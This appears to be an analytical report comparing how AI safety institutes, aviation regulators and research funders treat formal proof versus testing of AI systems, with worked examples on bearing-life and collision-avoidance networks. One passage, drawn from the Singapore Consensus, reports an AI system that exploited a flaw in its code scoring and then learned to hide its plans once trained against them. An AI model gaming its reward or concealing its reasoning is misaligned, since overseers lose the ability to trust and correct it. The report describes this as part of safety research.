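The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls medical devices. Developers must set measures and thresholds in advance, test these systems against them, and keep signed test reports. The systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure, including against inputs an attacker has designed to cause mistakes. The Act doesn't specify how developers should show that a system meets these requirements, so a proof could serve as evidence.

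Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. These standards will matter more than the wording of the Act, because a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. Most companies will therefore probably use whatever methods the standards recommend.

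One international standard is entirely about formal methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use them to assess the robustness of neural networks. It follows an earlier overview that covered statistical and empirical methods as well. The user first defines the range of inputs to study, then uses formal tools to check properties such as these:

- **Stability:** whether the output stays the same throughout the range.
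- **Sensitivity:** how much the output can change when the inputs change.
- **Relevance:** which inputs influence the output most, so that an expert can judge whether they are the right ones.
- **Reachability:** whether the system can ever produce a particular output or get into a particular state.

Suppose a bank's credit score rises by 0.5 points for every €1,000 of income and falls by 0.3 points for every €1,000 of debt. If an applicant's income and debt could each be wrong by up to €1,000, the score could be wrong by at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 points. Anyone who scores more than 0.8 points above the pass mark would therefore get the loan whatever the correct figures were. In a neural network, the effect of an extra €1,000 can differ from one applicant to another, so a formal tool has to find a limit on the error that holds across the whole range of possible figures.

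The standard explains how to establish such a limit, but the bank or its regulator has to set the largest acceptable one. Establishing a limit also wouldn't show that the score is fair or that income is a good predictor of repayment.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing their own standards for the Act, including one on accuracy and robustness. It is unclear whether that standard will recommend ISO/IEC 24029-2. If it does, companies would have a recognised way to submit a proof, though they could probably still submit tests instead.

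The European Commission favours tests in its preparations. Its *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) invited bids to develop procedures, tools and training for the national authorities that will check AI systems already on the market. The budget was €1.5 million, according to DevelopmentAid. The call describes these checks as "verification" in the broad sense, which is not limited to formal proof.

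### A network that predicts when bearings wear out

The EU's best example of a regulator studying proofs about a neural network comes from aviation. The AI Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes its own guidance on AI. In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published the results of ForMuLA, a project on whether formal methods could help get machine learning approved.

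Aviation engineers have a particular reason to look beyond tests when they use neural networks. For critical flight software, they usually have to show that their tests exercise every part of the code, which often exposes code that is untested or serves no purpose. But a neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for nearly every input, so a few tests can exercise all the code and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by an engineer at Collins, gives this as one reason the usual checks can't detect unintended behaviour.

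The network in ForMuLA estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. It reads sensor measurements taken over time, and maintenance staff on the ground use its estimate to decide when to replace the part. Collins also entered three versions of the network in VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest. These versions have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 numbers as input, according to Ladner and colleagues.

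The engineers wanted to prove properties of these kinds:

- A small change in the sensor readings doesn't change the estimate by much.
- The estimate moves in the right direction when the readings show steadily worsening wear.
- If the readings are within certain ranges, the estimate is within an expected range.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) checked the first two properties around individual examples from the test data, because proving them for every possible set of readings would have been too hard. They first tried to prove each property by calculating the range of possible outputs, much as interval arithmetic does, and combined this with simulations that searched for counterexamples. They report that the results confirmed the method was practical.

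A simple example shows what this approach can miss. Suppose a network estimates a bearing's remaining life in days from a single vibration reading v:

life = 100 − 20 × ReLU(v − 1) + 25 × ReLU(v − 3).

Between v = 1 and v = 3, each extra unit of vibration takes 20 days off the estimate, as it should. Above 3, the last term adds 25 days per unit, so the estimate rises by 5 days per unit. A bearing with v = 3 gets 60 days, while one that shakes harder, with v = 5, gets 70.

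Suppose the test data contains bearings with v = 1.5 and v = 2.5, and the engineers check every reading within 20% of each, from 1.2 to 1.8 and from 2 to 3. The estimate falls as vibration rises throughout both ranges, so both proofs succeed and the engineers don't find the fault above 3.

More test points would leave smaller gaps, but Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how much the local checks establish about the whole range. The contest's versions of the problem are also limited. Their stability properties allow large changes, of 5% to 40%, but only to between 2 and 16 of the network's inputs. The smallest input has 400 numbers, so at most 4% of them can change. The proof would not cover a fault that disturbed every sensor at once.

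### What the proofs would count towards

EASA's guidance sets objectives for developers, some of which call for evidence that a trained model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. EASA reported in its news item on ForMuLA that the project had identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" with such objectives. A proof about the bearing network could therefore supply part of the evidence for approving it. The developer would still have to show that the training data was good enough and that the finished software worked on its actual hardware.

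This is weaker than a rule that accepts proofs. In its summary of the project, EASA says that the report doesn't recommend any specific method or tool, and that formal methods need further development before they can handle larger networks. Three years later, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still found no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. According to Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026), the industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft was also unfinished.

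The benefit to an airline would be limited too. Operators can get "maintenance credit" for monitoring a part's health, which lets the monitoring replace some scheduled inspections. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) notes that they get it only for tasks that don't affect safety. Cofer suggested that ordinary testing might be enough for functions whose failure would have only minor effects. EASA and Collins may therefore have demonstrated proof on a network that could have been approved without it. This was still a sensible choice for a first trial, because a mistake would have done little harm.

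### Why narrow systems suit proof

Cofer thought that neural networks could eventually perform even the most critical functions on an aircraft if they were simple. A suitable network would take a small number of sensor readings, each with a known minimum and maximum. Its developers would have to rule out unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematics or extremely dense testing.

Dense testing becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs and 1,000 values for each, a grid has a million points, which a computer can test in seconds. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in VNN-COMP have five inputs, so the same grid would have 10¹⁵ points and take about 32 years to test at a million points a second. The verification tools in the contest can prove or disprove many properties of these networks within minutes, and their proofs also cover the values between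 the grid points.

Verification has found real faults in networks of this kind. Cofer describes using a verifier called Marabou, with two colleagues, on an experimental Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. When the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But when another aircraft was approaching and had already reached the minimum distance, the network didn't. The engineers could immediately recognise this as a fault because everyone agrees on what a collision is.

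A general-purpose model has no measurable input ranges and no agreed definition of failure, and it is far too large for today's verification tools. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that even for aircraft, formal methods have mostly proved selected properties over limited ranges. Nobody has used them to show that a collision-avoidance network agrees with the policy it replaces at every point of a complete grid.

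Some designers therefore choose models that are easier to verify. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* presents a model for estimating engine life that a solver could analyse exactly, unlike an ordinary network with a million parameters. Its developers haven't run a solver on it, so its properties remain unproved. Still, choosing a verifiable model is much easier than verifying one that wasn't designed for verification.

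Proof tends to work best where neural networks are least needed. Cofer notes that simple functions such as measuring fuel already have conventional solutions, and engineers use a network for these mainly to save memory or computing time. Machine learning is most useful for recognising what a camera sees, but the networks that do this are large and their requirements are hard to write down. Chatbots have both problems to a greater degree.

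### Where EU research money goes

EU research programmes support formal methods more directly than the AI Office does. The European Research Council (ERC), which lets scientists propose their own topics, has funded several projects on verifying neural networks:

- **FUN2MODEL** at the University of Oxford received about €2.4 million from 2019. Marta Kwiatkowska and her colleagues developed ways to prove facts about networks that make uncertain predictions. They also published a method for proving individual fairness, meaning that a network gives similar people similar results. This could be useful for the hiring and credit systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.
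- **VeriDeL** at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has a starting grant, a type normally worth up to €1.5 million. Its leader, Guy Katz, also led the development of Marabou. His team has made Marabou record its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

Horizon Europe funded MLEAP, a project for EASA on how to approve machine learning in aviation. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the project's purpose as recommending methods and tools for meeting the agency's requirements. ForMuLA's findings fed into the project. Numalis sells formal analysis of AI systems and had 23 employees at the time, according to project slides from EASA. It also edits an international standard on AI robustness, so a small company is helping to write the standards and to work out how a regulator might use them.

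Recent Horizon Europe calls are much larger but less specific. In January 2026 the Commission offered €307.3 million for digital technology, including €221.8 million for an initiative on trustworthy AI, data services and European autonomy (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls*, 2026). The initiative also covers robotics and quantum technology, and "trustworthy" can refer to many methods besides proof, so the total is a poor guide to how much formal verification will receive.

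### The four marks of weight

The AI Office's tender doesn't mention formal methods. The Code of Practice comes close to mentioning them when it lists quantitative guarantees among possible safeguards, but its rules on evidence are about evaluations. EASA has named formal methods and studied them in detail.

The AI Office isn't known to employ specialists in formal methods. EASA has relied on partners, including Collins Aerospace and Numalis, for most of its expertise in this area.

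The EU funds formal methods mainly through the ERC and Horizon Europe. The AI Office's €9 million is for risk models, tests and the software to run them.

Of the bodies compared so far, only the AI Office has legal power over the developers of frontier models, and the law requires those developers to supply tests. The Office could accept a proof as additional evidence, most easily about the software around a model. EASA could accept a proof as part of the case for a small network, but it doesn't require proofs or tell developers which tools to use.

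## What do other institutes and their international network do?

Singapore, Canada, France and South Korea also have AI safety institutes, and their joint publications are almost entirely about testing. Singapore's institute has listed mathematical proofs among its research topics, and France has some of the world's strongest public research on formal methods. All four belong to an international network whose shared advice covers how to run evaluations but includes nothing about proof.

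### Singapore's university institute

Nanyang Technological University (NTU) hosts the Singapore AI Safety Institute in its Digital Trust Centre. The centre runs the institute with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. Singapore AISI's *About Us* puts the centre's grant at S$50 million from October 2022. The grant is older than the institute and also pays for work on subjects such as data sharing, so it isn't a budget for AI safety.

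A university can employ people whose research has no immediate use, and NTU has a leading specialist in program verification. Luke Ong, dean of its computing college, made pioneering contributions to higher-order model checking, according to SICW's *Prof Luke Ong*, a conference biography. This method checks programs whose functions take other functions as inputs, such as a "retry" function that runs another function until it succeeds. Such programs can have infinitely many states, so a model checker can't visit them all. In 2006, Ong proved that an algorithm can still determine whether an idealised version of such a program meets a given specification, for a broad class of specifications.

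Singapore AISI's *Our Work* page lists "mathematical proofs for AI safety" as a research topic, along with explainability and machine unlearning (making a model forget something). The page uses the international network's old name, so the institute probably wrote it before December 2025. Its *About Us* page uses the new name and lists technical testing and studies of AI's effects on society, but not proofs. The institute may have changed its plans or shortened its description. It isn't known to have published a proof.

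### What the 2025 Singapore Consensus proposed

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Ong was one of eight planners. Three of the others, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had co-written the guaranteed safe AI framework, and its lead author, David Dalrymple, also contributed. These four probably deserve at least as much credit as Ong for how much the resulting document discusses proof.

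Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, treat specification as a research problem in its own right. They describe an AI system that wrote "let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how its code was scored. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. They suggest red teaming the specification as well as the finished system, by searching for behaviour that meets the specification but that nobody wants. This search would quickly find the sorting program that returns an empty list, but it wouldn't help when people disagree about what they want. Tegmark and colleagues call such disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest borrowing from voting and other accepted ways of settling disputes.

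The drafters define verification broadly, but single out formal verification as the special case that gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". They also describe three ways to design AI systems with guarantees:

- **Verifiable program synthesis:** turn something a neural network has learned into ordinary code, and prove the code correct.
- **World models with formal guarantees:** the approach of the guaranteed safe AI framework.
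- **Compositional verification:** build a system from smaller verified parts, starting with the hardware.

Program synthesis replaces a network with code, so the network itself doesn't need to be verified. In a 2024 paper that the drafters cite, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 62 simple computing tasks and automatically recovered working programs for 32. The drafters illustrate the limits of the approach with a physicist who could write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother. Much of what makes chatbots useful is closer to recognising a face.

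The drafters didn't expect any of this to work yet for a whole frontier model, but they thought guarantees for some parts of a system could leave people with less to supervise.

### A smaller place for proof in 2026

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* drops the separate section on guaranteed safety and reduces its three approaches to one sentence. It also renames "Quantitative and formal verification" as "Quantitative verification of safety properties", and says that current methods are neither common nor practical for frontier systems. Ong, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were all still on the steering committee, so the cut was not a result of any of them leaving.

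Casper and colleagues needed the space for other problems. They added a section on making society more resilient, because AI misuse and malfunctions had increased, and wrote a companion report on AI agents. Their summary for policymakers sets priorities in seven areas, from child safety to loss of control, and formal verification isn't a priority in any of them.

The omission is hardest to justify for cyberattacks. The document calls for tools that favour defenders and for faster ways to patch software. Three months later, Anthropic published proofs that rule out whole classes of flaws in 123 open-source libraries before anyone has to patch them.

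### Testing agents and languages

The Singapore institute's own projects follow the parts of the Consensus about assessing risk. On its page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it summarises a joint evaluation with South Korea's institute. The two institutes tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive data during 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Some agents completed a task correctly but mishandled data in the process, so a test that checked only the final result would have missed the failure.

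Twelve tasks are a small sample. An agent that ran each one once without a leak could still fail on up to 22% of similar tasks, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05.

Formal methods could help with part of this problem. Computer scientists have a precise specification called "non-interference", which requires that what one customer sees does not change when another customer's private data changes. An engineer could prove that the software around a large language model only ever loads the records of the customer being served, although nobody could prove non-interference for a model that has been given both customers' records.

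Language is the Singapore institute's other speciality. Lam Kwok Yan, who leads it, recommends testing whether answers are culturally acceptable in a familiar language before testing other languages, because doing both at once can give misleading results. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) also describes a model that misinterpreted specialised vocabulary in a medical report. It took "collateral" in "collateral ligament" to mean a financial asset and got the rest of its analysis wrong.

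The institute has translated local safety benchmarks with J-AISI and worked with Canada's institute on whether language models grade answers consistently across languages. Inconsistent grading can reverse a result. If a model gives 100 harmful answers out of 1,000 in both English and Malay, but the grader catches 90 of them in English and only 60 in Malay, the reported rates are 9% and 6%, and the model wrongly appears safer in Malay.

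In a 2026 red teaming challenge, people from 14 countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages.

### Singapore's money for software proofs

Singapore funds formal methods through its research system. The National University of Singapore (NUS) and Imperial College London are co-leading AI for Program Reasoning, a four-year, S$10 million programme. The researchers want AI to write specifications and proofs for large programs, including the Linux operating system, and to verify AI-written code. The programme is part of Singapore's national AI-for-Science scheme, according to NUS Computing's *Singapore using AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors*. The National Research Foundation runs that scheme and also helps to fund the Digital Trust Centre.

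Abhik Roychoudhury, the programme's co-leader at NUS, says a lack of specifications has been a key obstacle to proving software correct. He hopes AI agents can extract them by reading documentation and code together. Agents need the documentation too because the code may be wrong. Suppose a shop's website promises free delivery on orders of S$50 or more, but its code gives free delivery only above S$50. An agent that took its specification from the code alone would prove the code correct even if the shop intended the website's rule. If it also read the website, it could spot the conflict, though a person would still have to decide which rule was intended.

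### Canada, France and South Korea

The Canadian government set up its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute supports research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and through the government's National Research Council. It is also a partner in Britain's Alignment Project.

South Korea's institute is part of ETRI, a large government laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Its published work with other institutes covers agent testing and red teaming. Institutes choose joint projects that both partners can carry out, so these tests are a poor guide to the rest of the Korean institute's work.

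France has the closest institutional link to formal methods. Its institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing public bodies. They include LNE, the testing laboratory that worked on machine learning for the EU's aviation regulator, and Inria, the national computer science institute. Inria's researchers developed Rocq, the proof assistant in which Claude wrote its proofs about the 123 libraries. Inria also leads a publicly funded project called SAIF ("Safe AI through Formal Methods"). INESIA could therefore find experts on both testing and proofs among its own members.

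Other French public bodies support the verification of neural networks. CEA-List, a government research laboratory, helped pay for computing in the 2025 verification contest, according to Kaulen and colleagues. France's national research agency supported two of the researchers who wrote *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Their co-authors had grants from the European Research Council and two British research funders, one of them ARIA.

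Funding for the 2026 contest followed the same pattern. Companies paid for the computing, and Ladner and colleagues credit DARPA, the US Air Force, the US National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation with supporting the research. Neither list of funders includes an AI safety institute. Researchers who verify neural networks already work across borders, but through universities and research funders.

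### The network's joint tests

Ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to improve their methods.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. They learned that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the result.

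Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second exercise, which began in early 2025. The participants tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated grader. If the prompts were spread evenly, there were about 120 for each of the 50 combinations of language and subject. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on one combination would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 2.5%.

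The third exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led tests of data leaks and fraud, and the UK led tests of hacking. The participants concentrated on how to test agents and didn't try to rank the models. None of the three exercises used proofs.

### A new name and eight points of agreement

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). DSIT (2025), Britain's technology department, announced the change and said the UK would coordinate the network. The head of the British institute promised to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The new name commits the network to measurement and evaluation, a choice of method that the old name left open.

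In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed that, when planning tests, evaluators should set clear objectives, decide whether they want a model's best or typical performance, and consider different languages and cultures. It also agreed that they should check their results for mistakes, state how uncertain the results are, describe each test separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and make the main findings easy to understand.

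The members also listed five open questions. Three institutes had published answers by the time the members met again in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these answers.

| Open question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore: build realistic test environments, and judge how a system reaches a result as well as the result |
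| What information should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that would help attackers or give away test answers |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are short? | France: start with quick tests, and choose ones whose results could change a decision |
| Should evaluations start from a theory of how harm could happen? | None listed |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |

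Neither the points of agreement nor the questions mention proof. The question about whole systems was the best opportunity to mention it, because a system contains ordinary software that engineers can verify. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* rightly warns that a model with a high benchmark score can still fail once a company adds its own data and safeguards. The institute's answer is to judge samples of behaviour using a combination of fixed rules, language models and human graders.

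### The first shared guide

The network finished its first guide, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who run automated tests of language models. Its most useful rule is to keep the questions used for improving a test separate from those used for the final score. As a starting point, the guide recommends using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported result.

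Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the prompt. On a 100-question test, its score will typically be off by about 5 points. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and the errors are independent, the best score will be about 59% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 9 points, because the same prompt would average 50% on new questions.

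NAAIMES also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever is easy to score by machine, even if something else matters more. Formal methods carry a similar risk, since engineers may choose a property because they can prove it.

The guide lists six kinds of assessment that it leaves to others, including red teaming, tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps people. Formal methods aren't on that list either. The omission is only weak evidence of the members' views, because there is little reason to discuss proof in a guide to automated testing.

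### Does the network spread a preference for testing?

The members' preference for evaluation mostly predates the network. Britain and the US announced institutes built around evaluation a year before the network existed, and Singapore's IMDA released its testing tool, Moonshot, about six months before. The shared guide builds heavily on a draft from the American centre and also draws on British and Singaporean advice. NIST wrote that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of the American centre's existing efforts.

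The network probably strengthens the preference for tests, though, by making them easier to run. A new institute can download Moonshot or Inspect, the British equivalent, choose from the public benchmarks that come with them, and follow the shared guide. Joint exercises give its staff practice and colleagues to ask for help. Staff who wanted to verify the software around a model would have to look for tools and advice outside the network.

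It is harder to show that the network has turned any institute away from proof. Singapore's institute stopped listing proofs at about the time the network changed its name, but it was already developing tests, and the timing could be a coincidence. Institutes can also cooperate on work other than testing. Canada's and Australia's institutes both joined the Alignment Project, which pays for mathematical research, but through a British fund rather than the network.

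## Which explanations fit the differences?

An organisation's role explains its use of formal methods better than its country does. Research funders in Britain, the US, Japan and the EU all support formal methods, while the institutes that study AI models concentrate on testing. UK AISI is a partial exception because it has paid for a large amount of mathematical theory. Its budget and the people it hired probably explain this better than British politics or research traditions do.

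| Body | Names formal methods in its agenda | Employs people to work on them | Funds them | Accepts or requires proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Only to contrast them with its own approach | Has employed some experts | Funds theory, but the share for formal methods is unknown | Could accept one |
| CAISI | No | None known | No known grants | Could accept one |
| J-AISI | No | None known | No known grants | Could accept one |
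| EU AI Office | No | None known | No known grants | Could accept one in addition to tests |
| Singapore AISI | Lists proofs on one web page but not on a newer one | Its host university does | No known grants | No known policy |
| INESIA (France) | Not known | Its member Inria does | Not known | No known policy |
| EASA | Yes | Relies mostly on partners | Mainly through EU research programmes | Could accept one for a small network |
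| ARIA | Yes, as the centre of a programme | Small core team | Yes, in a £59 million programme | Requires them from some teams it pays |
| DARPA | Yes, in several programmes | A few programme managers | Yes, for many years | Requires them in some projects |
| JST (Japan) | In some projects | None known | Yes | Not applicable |
| ERC and Horizon Europe | In some projects | None known | Yes | Not applicable |

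Three things in the table need explaining. Nearly all the institutes rely on tests. UK AISI has funded theory on a larger scale than any other institute is known to have done. Britain and the US run large programmes devoted to proof, while Japan and the EU support it mostly through general research funding.

Officials have said little about the reasons for these differences. UK AISI's alignment team said it doesn't rely on full formal verification because such verification may be too hard to achieve. EASA has said that formal methods need more development before they can handle larger networks. J-AISI and CAISI aren't known to have explained why they leave formal methods out, so any account of their reasons is an inference from their mandates, budgets and work. Comparative studies of the institutes help only indirectly. Araujo and colleagues compared the institutes' functions, powers and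 funding, while *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared who designs and runs their joint tests.

### Proof doesn't yet reach frontier models

No institute can verify a frontier model with current tools. If this limit were the only factor, every institute would neglect formal proof to the same extent, and interest would be greatest where systems are small or easy to specify.

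Interest in formal methods is somewhat greater where proofs are easier to produce. EASA studied a small network that predicts when bearings will wear out, and DARPA's best results are for ordinary software. But ease doesn't fully explain the differences, because institutes with the same tools don't all treat proof alike. Some also ignore proofs that engineers can already produce. CAISI didn't mention formal verification when it asked the public how to secure AI agents, although much of an agent's security depends on ordinary software.

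An immature method can also attract funding. Dalrymple designed ARIA's programme around guarantees for AI partly because so few researchers were working on them. UK AISI's alignment team took the difficulty as a reason to look for a weaker kind of theorem. Whether a body sees an immature method as an opportunity or a distraction depends on its job, so readiness alone can't explain the variation.

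Many governments are still struggling with less ambitious methods. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what AI systems are permitted to do and controlling their deployment. A government that can't yet run good tests is unlikely to start with proofs, although model checkers are well suited to checking limits on permissions.

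The next year or two will test this explanation better. Since October 2026, when Anthropic published its proofs about 123 open-source libraries, cost has been a much weaker reason to ignore verified software. If readiness was the main obstacle, institutes should soon start asking developers whether they have verified the software that contains their models. They have had little time to react. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide from CAISI, but the guide is about measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

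### Mandates and deadlines

A minister who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous needs an answer before the company releases it. Tests can usually provide one in time. If deadlines determine the choice of method, bodies that report on new models will tend to rely on tests, and those that have years to work will tend to be more open to proof.

The UK government founded its institute to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and expected evaluations to act as an early warning system. In answers to Parliament, Clark (2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*) said the institute's purpose was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) said its role was to build evidence for government decisions. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling Parliament that the institute had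 tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch. The government then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators.

The American centre faces similar pressures. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the centre received 17 tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan, covering measurement, standards, security and competition with other countries. One of its six teams builds the infrastructure for "quick-turnaround" evaluations. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST described its evaluations of Chinese models as "rapid-fire".

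The centre's access agreements also suit testing. They give evaluators access to the models, but the terms in NIST's presentation don't mention the source code of the systems that contain the models. Engineers would need that code to verify those systems. CAISI could ask for it, but the companies take part voluntarily and might refuse.

Timing matters even more because access is voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes UK AISI's operating model as dependent on seeing the most advanced models before their release. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. A delay of that length may prevent an evaluator from warning anyone before a launch, but it would have little effect on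 someone proving a theorem about training.

For the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), its mandate is a better explanation than deadlines. J-AISI has mainly written guides and isn't known to have tested unreleased models, so it has had no launch dates to meet. By its own account, the Cabinet Office and ministries issue policies and directives, and the institute then studies safety evaluations and standards. Araujo and colleagues found that it had explicitly said it would not do research and development. The EU AI Office's mandate also points to tests, since the AI Act requires companies to supply them.

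The British institute's mandate allowed for more research on proofs than its daily work suggests. The UK government wrote in 2023 that evaluations alone were not sufficient and might have fundamental limitations. It told the institute to also pursue foundational research, including promising directions that others had neglected. The alignment team's theorems fit that description well. But permission to do theory was not enough to produce such work. The American institute's early plans, which Araujo and colleagues quote, also allowed for foundational research, and it didn't develop a comparable programme.

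Institutes test models because governments told them to, but this explanation risks being circular because it leaves open why governments chose tests. Araujo and colleagues suggest that evaluations are useful to governments because officials can decide in advance what to do if a model passes or fails, and because the results give officials in different countries a shared language. That seems plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation rather than a reason ministers have given.

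### Do institutes leave proof to research agencies?

Britain and the US each have an institute that tests models and a research agency that funds work on formal proofs. This could be a sensible division of labour. An institute in a country with a strong agency of this kind could leave formal methods to the agency, while an institute without one would have to do more itself.

There is some official support for this in Britain. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI described ARIA and UK AISI as complementary. Araujo and colleagues identified Safeguarded AI as perhaps the clearest example of a government with an institute having AI safety expertise outside it. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026) raised both subjects with the same minister.

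But nobody seems to have planned this division of work. Dalrymple wrote an early version of his programme in 2022, before the institute existed. DARPA started HACMS in 2012, more than a decade before the US had an AI safety institute. No published document shows that CAISI left out formal methods because DARPA was working on them. The division probably arose because governments gave new institutes an urgent job while existing agencies continued their own work.

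Japan and the EU divide the work between research funders and safety bodies in the same way. JST has paid for proved driving rules, while J-AISI writes guides to testing. The ERC and Horizon Europe pay for research on verifying neural networks, while the AI Office buys evaluations. Research funders pay for proofs in all four places, whether or not there is an agency like ARIA.

The funders choose projects differently, though, which helps to explain why the British and American programmes stand out. ARIA and DARPA let a director or programme manager choose a problem and then look for people to solve it. At the ERC, scientists propose their own topics, so support for formal methods is spread across separate projects. JST's ERATO scheme falls in between, giving a single director a large project. One manager at a directed agency can therefore create a large programme on proof for AI, while elsewhere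 many reviewers have to approve many smaller proposals.

A division of labour doesn't predict which institutes do theory. The UK has ARIA, so UK AISI should have the least need to pay for mathematics, yet it has paid for the most. J-AISI and the EU AI Office have no agency like ARIA and do less. A working division of labour would also require institutes to use what the agencies produce. CAISI's published plans don't mention DARPA's search for mathematical guarantees about AI, and nobody has turned JST's driving rules into instructions for the companies that read J-AISI's guides.

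Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to develop a research agenda with ARIA on a subject such as AI verification, in a broad sense of the term. They advise against the institute becoming a research funder. If the government took their advice, the two British bodies would divide their work more sharply. UK AISI would have less reason to run another programme like the Alignment Project, its largest contribution to mathematical research so far.

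### Size and hiring

A large institute can spare a few people for work that may not produce results for years. One formal methods specialist would make up about 3% of the staff at the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), but only 0.5% at UK AISI. J-AISI compared the four main bodies' staff in March 2026, and most of its figures need some qualification.

| Body | J-AISI's estimate | Other evidence |
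|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 200 | More than 100 technical staff, by its own count |
| CAISI | About 60 | About a dozen in 2024 |
| EU AI Office | About 60 | More than 125, according to the European Commission |
| J-AISI | About 30 | This is its own figure and includes part-time staff |

UK AISI's figure covers only technical staff, so it is compatible with a total of 200. The figure of 60 for the American institute comes from Araujo and colleagues and dates from 2024. It may be out of date because the centre has since lost people, and NIST's careers page doesn't give a total. J-AISI may have counted only part of the EU AI Office, which also employs lawyers and policy specialists.

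Size fits the British case, since the UK institute is the largest and has also done the most theory. That pattern doesn't hold among the others. CAISI had about twice as many people as J-AISI, but neither is known to have employed anyone to work on formal methods. ARIA has a small core team but does far more for formal methods, because it can pay researchers at universities and companies.

Grant budgets therefore matter more than staff numbers. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year. NIST's own figure is $11 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses $15 million and considers it too small for the centre's tasks. On any of these figures, the Alignment Project's £27 million is more than two years of CAISI's funding. CAISI couldn't have run a similar programme without giving up nearly all its other work.

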